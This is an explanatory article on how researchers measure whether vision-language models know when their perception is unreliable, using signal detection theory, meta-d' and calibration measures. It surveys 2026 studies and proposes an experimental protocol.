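# Measuring whether vision-language models know when their perception is unreliable

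## What would it mean for a model to know it cannot see well?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and look over medical scans, and most will state their confidence in an answer if asked. Researchers have begun to study whether that confidence tracks how accurately the model sees. Their methods come largely from psychologists, who have long studied the same question in people.

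Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on 1,000 everyday photographs, both clear and with artificial fog added. Each photograph had a red box around one object, and the model had to choose the object's name from four options. It was right 99% of the time on the clear photographs. In the thickest fog, with visibility of about 2 metres, it was right 25% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 90%. That accuracy is the rate expected from guessing and no better than the model's score on a plain grey rectangle.

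### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection between the two. The encoder usually cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. The connection converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's tokens for words and pieces of words.

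That conversion can lose much of the picture. In Qwen3-VL, the connection compresses every 2-by-2 block of visual features into a single token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, compresses further, dividing an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averaging them into 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

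From here on, the model handles the image much as it handles text. The visual tokens sit in the language model's context alongside the words of the question, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for an earlier Qwen model. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the question offers options A to D, each letter gets some probability, and the most likely letter is the answer. The model states its confidence the same way, by producing the most likely digits after the word "Confidence". Nothing in this procedure forces those digits to match the probability of the chosen letter, or to depend on how much of the object is visible through the fog, so any such link has to come from training.

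### Where perception fails

Online services shrink large images to fit their own limits, so detail can be lost before the model receives the picture. In an example from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Anthropic's Claude. Vohra and Xu also tested seven models on reading printed codes. On a small image, every model could read capitals 6 pixels tall or smaller at least half the time. They predict that the letters would need to be 10 to 13 pixels tall on a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels at default settings. The user sees the full photograph on the screen, with no sign that the model received less detail.

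Patches also cause problems because an object may fall inside one patch or straddle several. A very large image produces so many tokens that the language model's attention is spread thinly across them. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested such effects by placing pictures on larger white canvases without changing the pictures' pixels. Padding in both directions reduced accuracy by at most 10%, while padding in one direction reduced it by 5% to 18%, even though it produces fewer tokens. In that test, an unusual image shape therefore reduced accuracy more than thinly spread attention did.

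Information is also lost in the scene. One object can hide part of another (occlusion), while fog, blur and sensor noise leave the whole object in view but remove the contrast that sets it apart.

VLMs also tend to report what is usual for an object instead of what the image shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) pairs images of familiar things with altered versions that have an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. It tested how well 16 VLMs counted the parts, including 14 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and two commercial ones. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count.

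When the researchers replaced the creature's name in the question with "animal", the results hardly changed. The models didn't need a word like "parrot" to prompt the stock answer of two legs, because recognising the creature in the picture was enough.

In the extreme case, the model receives no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

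### Two judgments, and three ways to read one of them

All of these cases involve a judgment about the image, such as what is in the box or how many ears the rabbit has. Psychologists call this the type-1 task, and type-1 sensitivity is how well an observer tells the possible stimuli apart. The type-2 task is to judge how likely one's own answer is to be right. A short-sighted man who says "I can't make that out" does badly at the type-1 task but well at the type-2 task. Someone can also see well and still be bad at the type-2 task, like a sharp-eyed witness who is certain of everything.

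Commercial models differ in this respect too. When a detail was lost from a photograph, the Claude and Gemini models that Vohra and Xu tested replied about half the time that they could not tell. Gemini was far more likely to mislead its user, giving a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

Researchers read a model's type-2 judgment in three ways. Stated confidence is whatever the model puts into words or numbers in its reply. Answer probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to its own answer, which a researcher reads from the model and which an ordinary user never sees. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B gave these results:

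| Read-out | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% on average |
| Answer probability | 81% on average |
| Abstention, when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | 93% of questions |
| Abstention, when the option read "I don't know" | 64% of questions |

The model reported 90% confidence in its answers, but it declined to answer 93% of the same questions once it had a suitable way to do so. Whether it "knew" that the fog was too thick depends on whether we judge by its stated confidence or by how often it declined to answer.

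Abstention rates need careful interpretation, though, because abstaining is a yes-or-no choice that depends on a criterion, the amount of evidence at which an observer switches from one response to another. Rewording the option changed the abstention rate by 29 points while the fog stayed the same. A model can also have a high rate because it declines to answer nearly everything. SmolVLM2, another small model in the experiment, chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the *clear* photographs, although it could name 85% of the objects when it had to choose.

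### Sensitivity and calibration

A model's confidence can be good in two senses. Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the type-2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

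Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Anna says she is 100% confident whenever she is right and 99% confident whenever she is wrong. Ben says he is 90% confident every time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses Anna's pattern to distinguish the two properties.

Anna's type-2 AUROC is a perfect 1 because she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. But her calibration is bad, because she claimed near-certainty on the ten questions she got wrong. Her ECE is about 10 percentage points. If she had missed half the questions, it would be about 50, and her AUROC would still be 1. Ben's ECE is zero, but his type-2 AUROC is 0.5 because he gives every answer the same confidence.

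Suppose a supervisor has time to check ten answers from each of them. Checking the ten that Anna marked 99% catches all her errors. With Ben, the supervisor has to pick at random and can expect to catch one error, even though Ben has the better ECE.

Anna's fault is also easier to repair. Someone who has seen her record can learn to read "99%" as "wrong", but relabelling a number that never changes adds no information. Calibration still matters to someone who has a single answer and no record to consult, because they would take Anna's 99% at face value.

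In thick fog, Qwen3-VL-2B has a calibration error of 65 points. A well-calibrated observer with nothing to see would report 25% confidence. It would be unfair to judge the model in the same fog on type-2 sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because its right answers are lucky guesses that no observer could tell from the wrong ones. Type-2 sensitivity is limited by how much the observer saw, so psychologists compare d', which measures perception, with meta-d', which measures confidence.

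### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" in 1971 and popularised "metacognition" in 1979, defining it as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena". Early work on metacognition dealt mostly with memory and child development. Confidence ratings are much older than either term. Rahnev (2021), in *Visual Metacognition*, cites an example from 1884, but notes that early researchers used the ratings to understand vision and had little interest in the ratings themselves.

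That changed in the late 2000s, when brain studies of confidence and better measures of it arrived at about the same time. A series of experiments then showed that confidence and accuracy can diverge. In a typical experiment, a person judges a simple display and then rates how sure they are, over many trials. Rahnev's everyday example of judging one's own perception is a driver who slows down in fog because they recognise how poorly they can see.

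Rahnev defines metacognitive ability as the extent to which confidence ratings predict accuracy. This definition requires only a confidence rating and an accuracy score, so it can apply to a model whether or not the model feels unsure of anything. Here, a model "knows" its view is poor if some signal from it (a stated confidence rating, a probability, a refusal) changes measurably with its accuracy.

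### How well models see in late 2026

The best current models get simple visual questions right on most tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study published in November, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy. Of these, 316 came with an image, such as one about how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when the researchers required right answers to all four variants on four tries each, those five models' average dropped to 85.8%.

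Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounts made up 23%. Occlusion contributed to 16% of the failed cases, such as those where keys were bunched together on a ring.

Longer reasoning did little to help on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistent success rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions.

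The 73% may not hold in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The figure also depends on how an AI model sorted the errors by cause, though a second model from another company produced nearly the same share, 72%.

Strong models can still fail at harder visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tests models on problems that require scanning a whole picture or tracing a path through it. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

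Kelly and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the wrong answers. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers labelled only the wrong answers, so these figures are not a ranking of self-knowledge. A model that hedged on 39% of all its answers, right or wrong, would also score 39% here.

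## How is knowing measured apart from seeing?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people can tell when their perception is reliable, separately from how well they see. The theory describes mathematically how an observer chooses between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy.

### Left or right?

Suppose an observer looks at two grey patches and has to say whether the left or the right one has the higher contrast. Each look yields evidence that we can represent as a number, positive if it favours "right" and negative if it favours "left". Because of noise, the same difference in contrast yields a different number each time. The standard theory assumes that these numbers follow two equally wide bell curves (normal distributions), one for trials where the right patch has the higher contrast and one for trials where the left patch does.

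The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d'. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. If d' is 2, the curves still overlap, so even an observer who reasons perfectly will sometimes get a misleading number.

The criterion, c, is the point on the line above which the observer answers "right". Nobody can observe d' or c directly, but two proportions are enough to work them out. The hit rate H is how often the observer answers "right" when the right patch has the higher contrast. The false-alarm rate F is how often the observer answers "right" when the left patch does. Then:

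d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, and answers 84% of trials correctly. A second observer answers "right" only on strong evidence, with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. This observer answers only 74% of trials correctly, but d' is still 0 − (−2) = 2. The second observer sees just as well as the first but has a criterion of 1 instead of 0.

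The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models' decisions about whether to act, counting a hit when a model acts and should, and a false alarm when it acts and shouldn't.

### Confidence as a second decision

After each answer, the observer says "confident" or "not confident". We can treat this as another detection task, in which the observer tries to detect its own right answers. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, define the type-2 hit rate as the share of right answers given with confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate as the share of wrong answers given with confidence.

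The type-2 hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise if the observer says "confident" more readily, so one pair of rates can't separate self-knowledge from a general tendency to report confidence. A longer rating scale helps. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a method that uses a scale from 1 to 4 and counts ratings of 2 and above as "confident", then 3 and above, then only 4. Each split gives a pair of type-2 rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the type-2 AUROC.

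An observer who is more willing to report high confidence sits further along the same curve, so the area under it stays the same. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, however, can change with this willingness. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates every answer low out of shyness, for whom the correlation would be poor even if they could tell good answers from bad ones.

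The type-2 AUROC mixes knowing with seeing because it depends on d'. At a d' of 0, every right answer is a lucky guess. As d' rises, right answers come with stronger evidence and errors increasingly come from borderline evidence, so the two become easier to tell apart. Under the standard theory, an observer who uses all the available evidence has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.66 when d' is 1, and about 0.80 when d' is 2. If training raised a VLM's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80, the model might only have learned to see better.

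Fleming and Lau advise against putting the type-2 rates into the formula for d'. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the evidence behind wrong answers is only the tail of a bell curve, the part that fell on the wrong side of the criterion. A "type-2 d'" computed this way still changes with the observer's boldness, whose effect it was meant to remove.

### What d' would explain this confidence?

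Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a less direct measure called meta-d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. The ideal observer bases confidence on the same evidence as the answer, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the criterion. Barrett, Dienes and Seth define meta-d' similarly, as the d' that would have led to the observed ratings if the person had used all the evidence behind the answers.

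For an ideal observer, d' and the criterion determine the whole type-2 ROC. Curves for different values of d' don't overlap, as Fleming and Lau point out, so a single point is enough to identify the curve.

Here is an example with no bias towards either answer. An observer with a d' of 2 is right on 84% of trials and says "confident" on 82% of the right answers. An ideal observer with the same d' who was confident that often would also say "confident" on 42% of the errors. But our observer says it on 66% of them. To find meta-d', we look for the ideal observer who would do the same:

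| d' of the ideal observer | Share of errors called "confident", if 82% of right answers are |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 42% |

The match is at 1, so meta-d' is about 1. Dividing this by the actual d' of 2 gives an M-ratio, also called metacognitive efficiency, of about 0.5. When judging confidence, the observer uses about half of the evidence that was available for the answer. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence allows, and 0 means that the observer is no more confident when right than when wrong.

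Maniscalco and Lau's 2014 chapter simulates one way that half of the evidence could go missing. They gave a simulated observer a d' of 2 and ran 10 million trials. After each answer but before the confidence rating, they added fresh noise as large as the noise already in the evidence. The fitted meta-d' was 1.07. Something similar could happen to a person whose memory of the patches had faded by the time of the rating.

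Meta-d' can't show that this is what happened, though, because an observer whose standard for "confident" drifts from trial to trial would also get a low meta-d', even with no extra noise in the evidence. The paper calls the measure "descriptive but not explanatory".

### Fitting the number

With only two confidence levels, a table like the one above is enough. Longer scales give several points on the curve, and usually no ideal observer matches them all exactly. Maniscalco and Lau therefore use maximum likelihood, which finds the ideal observer that would have been most likely to produce the data.

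On a scale from 1 to 4, the data consist of 16 counts, one for each combination of stimulus, answer and rating. The computer starts with a guess at meta-d' and at six confidence thresholds, three for "left" answers and three for "right" ones. From these, it calculates how probable each rating is for each stimulus and answer. Take a rating of 3 on a correct "right" answer. Its probability is the area under the "right" bell curve between the thresholds for ratings 3 and 4, divided by all the area under that curve above the criterion:

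p = [Φ(t₄ − m/2) − Φ(t₃ − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(k − m/2)]

Here m is the guess at meta-d', k is the ideal observer's criterion, and t₃ and t₄ are the two thresholds. Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

The computer then scores the guess by multiplying each of the 16 counts, n, by the logarithm of its probability and adding up the results:

log L = Σ n × log p

A guess at meta-d' and the thresholds scores badly if it assigns low probability to common ratings. The computer adjusts both until the score stops improving, and the final meta-d' is the estimate.

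The search has two constraints. The thresholds must stay in order, so that a rating of 4 always takes more evidence than a rating of 3. The ideal observer must also have the same bias as the real one, or a preference for answering "left" could show up as a difference in self-knowledge. Maniscalco and Lau match the biases by requiring both observers to have the same ratio of criterion to d'.

Each answer gets its own confidence thresholds because an observer may demand more evidence before feeling sure of "left" than of "right". Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers whose d' is 2. One uses the same standard for both answers and says "confident" on 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. The other uses uneven standards and does so on 54% and 14%. Pooling the two answers makes the uneven observer look worse at self-assessment, although the evidence is equally good. In meta-d', this gap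 counts as a difference in thresholds. Maniscalco and Lau accept that one could reasonably count it as a failure of self-knowledge, and they supply code for that approach too.

### A weak observer and a strong one

Compare the observer in the example with a weaker one, whose d' is only 1 but whose confidence uses all the evidence. Over 1,000 trials each, they would do this:

| | Weak observer | Strong observer |
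|---|---|---|
| d' | 1 | 2 |
| Right answers | 691 | 841 |
| Right answers called "confident" | 568 (82%) | 691 (82%) |
| Wrong answers | 309 | 159 |
| Wrong answers called "confident" | 204 (66%) | 105 (66%) |
| meta-d' | 1 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

The two observers share a point on the type-2 ROC. If the strong observer's ratings also matched those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1 at every other threshold, the two observers would have identical curves and AUROCs. It would then be impossible to tell from the curve alone which observer had weak sight and perfect self-knowledge and which had strong sight and poor self-knowledge.

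The M-ratio distinguishes the weak observer from the strong one, which matters for improving them. The weak observer's confidence is already as good as its evidence allows, so it can improve only by seeing better. The strong observer could become much better at flagging its errors without seeing any better.

An observer with a high M-ratio can still be the worse one to rely on. The strong observer's "not confident" answers are right 74% of the time, as often as the weak observer's "confident" answers. Someone choosing between them for a job would normally want the strong one, so any report of the M-ratio should also include d'.

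Fleming and Lau apply the same reasoning to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst on a test misjudge their own performance most. We should expect some of this misjudgment even from people with perfect metacognitive efficiency, because poor performers have poorer evidence to judge by. The original studies also compared each person's score with a single overall self-rating, which can't show whether someone is bad at spotting their mistakes or just reluctant to admit to a low score. Distinguishing between the two requires a confidence rating on every trial.

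In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4 was consistently more accurate than people across several kinds of task, but the people had higher and steadier metacognitive efficiency.

### A demonstration on text

Servajean and Servajean tested whether the choice of measure makes a practical difference for language models. They used three models from the second half of 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three two-choice tasks:

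- decide whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative in sentiment (20,000 trials)
- decide whether a sentence came from a spoken or a written source (10,000 trials)
- decide whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence (10,000 trials)

The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as the answer, and every sentence went into a new conversation.

| Model | Task | d' | Type-2 AUROC | M-ratio |
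|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Spoken or written | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | Spoken or written | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | Spoken or written | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
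| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly above 0 and below 1, so the models' stated confidence carried information about their accuracy but did not reflect all of the available evidence.

AUROC and M-ratio disagree most when the same model is compared across tasks. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, but its M-ratio was about 0.7 on both. It was much worse at finding deleted words, while its confidence lost about the same share of the evidence on each task. From AUROC alone, a reader would conclude that DeepSeek could judge its answers about sentiment but had almost no idea when it had missed a deleted word. GPT-5's M-ratio was also steady across tasks while its AUROC changed. Mistral's M-ratio, however, fell from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.77 and 0.69 on the other two tasks.

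AUROC and M-ratio can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on spoken and written sentences (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to show that the measures can conflict, but few people would compare different models on different tasks in practice. When they compared different models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. AUROC is therefore reasonable for ranking models that do a task about equally well, but risky for comparing results on easy tasks with results on hard ones.

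Differences in d' probably don't explain the whole gap. The models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task, and elsewhere Mistral used essentially two ratings. Giving many answers the same rating lowers the measured AUROC even when d' stays the same.

### Does the criterion move when an error is costly?

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would change their answers when one kind of mistake became more serious. They repeated the three tasks without confidence ratings. In some prompts they described one answer as high-risk, in some they described the other as high-risk, and in the rest they did not mention risk. A cautious observer should require stronger evidence before giving the high-risk answer, which would appear as a shift in the criterion.

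GPT-5's criterion shifted strongly on every task. On missing words, it was −0.03 with no warning, −1.43 when one answer was risky and 0.77 when the other was. DeepSeek's and Mistral's criteria usually moved in the right direction, but less reliably. On sentiment, DeepSeek's criterion was 0.21 with no warning, and the two warnings moved it only to 0.14 and 0.31. One of the warnings had no significant effect on Mistral's criterion for spoken and written sentences.

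If a warning changed only the model's caution, d' would stay the same. For GPT-5 on missing words, d' differed by 41% between the neutral prompt and one of the warnings, so that warning changed more than the model's willingness to answer. When the researchers divided each criterion by d' to allow for this, the pattern of shifts remained.

The result also helps in interpreting abstention rates. Rewording the "cannot tell" option, or warning a VLM that errors have serious consequences, could make it decline more often, and so give fewer wrong answers, without making it better at recognising which answers are wrong.

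### A protocol for images

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a meta-d' computed from a VLM's stated confidence about images. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested models on written cases and calls for a similar approach with visual evidence.

The closest study is *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which computed meta-d' for CLIP, ALIGN, SigLIP and MetaCLIP and used it to decide which of two models to trust on each picture. These models match pictures to labels and don't write replies, so the study used the probability of the top label as the confidence. It estimated meta-d' from only 100 trials at a time. The better of MetaCLIP and SigLIP was right on more than 98% of the pictures, which leaves one or two errors per 100 trials, far too few to show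 much about how the model's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Combining the models still raised accuracy by up to 1.8 points, but this doesn't establish how well any of them detects its own mistakes.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. A reasonable version, based on the methods above, would go like this:

1. **Make a new image for every trial.** Show two patches side by side, with the higher contrast on the left half the time. Showing both options at once also makes the theory's assumption of equally wide bell curves safer, as Servajean and Servajean note. A person who sees the same image twice gets slightly different evidence each time, but a VLM that always picks its most probable output gives the same answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, solved this for contrast and other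 simple tasks by keeping the strength of the evidence fixed while varying irrelevant details, such as the exact noise and position. They took confidence from the model's output layer, so their experiments don't fill the gap.

2. **Hold accuracy at about 75%.** Try several contrast differences on a separate set of images, choose the one that gives this accuracy, and use it throughout. If easy and hard images are mixed, a model can look good at judging its answers just by noticing which images are easy. Accuracy near 100% is no use either. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 made too few errors for a stable type-2 AUROC.

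3. **Ask for the answer and a rating from 1 to 4 in one reply.** Start a new conversation for each image. A short scale leaves more trials at each level. Every model should get the same scale, because changing the number of levels can change the measured efficiency, an effect that *Rescaling confidence* (2026) set out to study in language models using meta-d'.

4. **Check that the ratings are usable.** Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, got a readable confidence value from SmolVLM-Instruct in only one of five pilot attempts, even after trying three prompts. A model may also give every answer the same rating. That is a finding in its own right, but it leaves nothing for the fitting procedure to work with.

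5. **Run at least 4,000 trials.** At 75% accuracy, this gives about 1,000 errors. Servajean and Servajean needed 20,000 trials to get slightly more than that on the sentiment task, because the models were right so often. Even large samples can leave wide margins when a model uses few ratings. After 10,000 trials, the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio on missing words still ran from 0.58 to 0.81.

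6. **Fit meta-d' with existing software.** The package described by Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), in *metasignal*, needs only the stimulus, answer and rating for each trial, plus the number of rating levels. Their worked example shows why sample size matters. It simulates an observer with a true d' of 1.8 and a true M-ratio of 1, and from 800 trials the program estimates 1.93 and 0.955. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends assuming equally wide bell curves unless the experiment also varies how common or how costly each answer is.

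7. **Repeat the test at about 85% accuracy.** If only the model's sight has improved, the AUROC should rise while the M-ratio stays roughly where it was. The M-ratio isn't perfectly independent of d', so a small change between the two levels would mean little.

The write-up should report d', the criterion and the raw type-2 rates alongside the M-ratio. Readers can then see whether a low M-ratio comes from confident errors or hesitant correct answers, and whether the model favours one answer. Such preferences can be large. Kumaran and colleagues found that when two circles were the same size, Qwen 2.5 7B picked the lower one as larger only about 12.5% of the time.

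A study would also benefit from recording the answer probability on every trial, sorting it into four levels and fitting a second meta-d' to it. If answer probability gave an M-ratio of 0.9 and stated confidence gave 0.3, most of the evidence about accuracy would be present in the model's output layer but missing from its stated confidence. Training the model to report its confidence better might then help. If both gave 0.3, better reporting of the answer probability would gain little.

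## When do the measures mislead?

The protocol for images requires a two-choice task, a single level of difficulty and a short rating scale. Without these precautions, a study can produce a plausible number that measures something other than intended, or very little.

### An M-ratio without two choices

Psychologists designed meta-d' for tasks with two possible stimuli and two possible answers. Many questions people ask models, such as "What is the man holding?", don't have two fixed answers, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d'.

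Cacioli (2026) encountered this problem with text in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer rather than asking the models to state it.

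The first version of the paper reported that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an M-ratio of 0.79 on science questions and between 0.96 and 1.20 in three other subjects, so the model seemed unusually bad at judging its answers about science.

Cacioli computed d' by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and the model's level of confidence as its response. A hit was a right answer given with high confidence, and a false alarm was a wrong answer given with high confidence. The resulting hit and false-alarm rates are type-2 rates, so d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of confidence against correctness, and neither measured how much the model knew.

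Two models can have the same M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') even when one is far better at spotting its errors. Suppose one model is confident in 84% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones, while another is confident in 60% and 40%. If the evidence follows the standard bell curves, d' and meta-d' are both 2 for the first model and both about 0.5 for the second, so each model has an M-ratio of 1. The second version of the paper, dated 15 July 2026, withdrew the M-ratios for this reason. Those that differed from 1 had mostly done so because the bell curves differed in width.

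By then Cacioli had already based an experiment on the old figures. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on science questions did not measurably improve its meta-d' in science. But storing the same model's weights at a different numerical precision moved its M-ratio on arts questions from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest. The questions were identical, and arts had the highest type-2 AUROC at both precisions. Cacioli traced the change to the division by d', which was below 0.5 for some subjects. After the July correction, there is little reason to read either set of ratios as a profile of the model's self-knowledge.

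### A scorer that missed right answers

The third version, from 30 July, corrected another mistake. The marking program had accepted an answer only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers or had a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. It would reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the accepted answer was "Canberra", because most of the letters in the longer answer have no counterpart in the shorter one, which reduces the similarity to about 0.36. Human checks showed that the program had been rejecting right answers at a rate of 53% for one model and 26% for another, with the most long-winded model affected most.

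Type-2 measures depend on these marks as much as accuracy does. A confident right answer that the program marks wrong counts as a confident error. Bad marking can also make a model's confidence look more informative than it is. If a model's long answers tend to have lower probabilities than its short ones, and the program rejects long answers, the model's confidence will appear to predict errors when it really predicts length.

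The second version reported that the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about its errors. Mistral was the least accurate and its confidence was the most informative, while Gemma-2 was the most accurate and its confidence was the least informative. After Cacioli corrected the marking to recognise accepted answers inside longer replies, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Mistral's confidence was now less informative than the basic Llama-3 model's in all six subjects. Gemma-2 still ranked last on both sets.

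Even the corrected program is unreliable for ranking models with close scores. Of the answers it still rejects, 18.4% are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4. The same problem can arise with open questions about images, for instance when a model answers "mug" and the answer key has "cup". To correct for this, people can check a sample of rejected answers from each model. Checking only a pooled sample would not show whether the program makes more of these errors on one model than another.

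### Measuring confidence in bits

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs no d'. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed using it to measure how much a person's confidence reveals about whether their answer is right. Cacioli divides it by the entropy of correctness, which is how uncertain we would be about an answer before seeing the confidence:

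efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Here is a model that gets half of 100 questions right:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 10 | 40 |

Before we see the model's confidence, each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If confidence is high, the answer has an 80% chance of being right, which leaves 0.72 bits. Low confidence also leaves 0.72 bits, because the answer then has an 80% chance of being wrong. Confidence therefore removes 0.28 of the original 1 bit, so the efficiency is 0.28.

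The division matters when models differ in accuracy. If a model gets 90% right, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove. Confidence that removes 0.14 bits removes half as much as in the table, but its efficiency is about 0.30.

Fitousi (2025) points out in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* that this measure doesn't require bell curves. It also works for any number of possible answers, but it needs a correction for sample size, because even random confidence ratings will match correctness a little by luck. Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times to estimate how much information luck alone would produce, then subtracted that amount.

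The resulting efficiency differs from an M-ratio. In a worked example from *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (2025), confidence removes 0.14 of 0.88 bits of uncertainty, an efficiency of 0.16, but that is 2.5 times as much information as the standard theory predicts for an observer with the same d'. In a two-choice task, efficiency can't reach 1 unless the observer makes no errors, because an observer who was certain that an answer was wrong would switch to the other one.

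More importantly, the new measure doesn't separate how well a model recognizes its errors from how well it perceives. An accurate model's few errors may be near misses that are hard for anyone to detect, and dividing by the entropy of correctness doesn't allow for that. In Cacioli's corrected data, the measure ranked the four models in the same order as type-2 AUROC. For open questions, we can measure how informative a model's confidence is, but we have no good substitute for the M-ratio used in two-choice tasks.

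### Three numbers out of a hundred

Models that rate their confidence from 0 to 100 make few of the fine distinctions the scale allows. In *Beyond 0–100*, the revised version of *Rescaling confidence*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on three sets of text questions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

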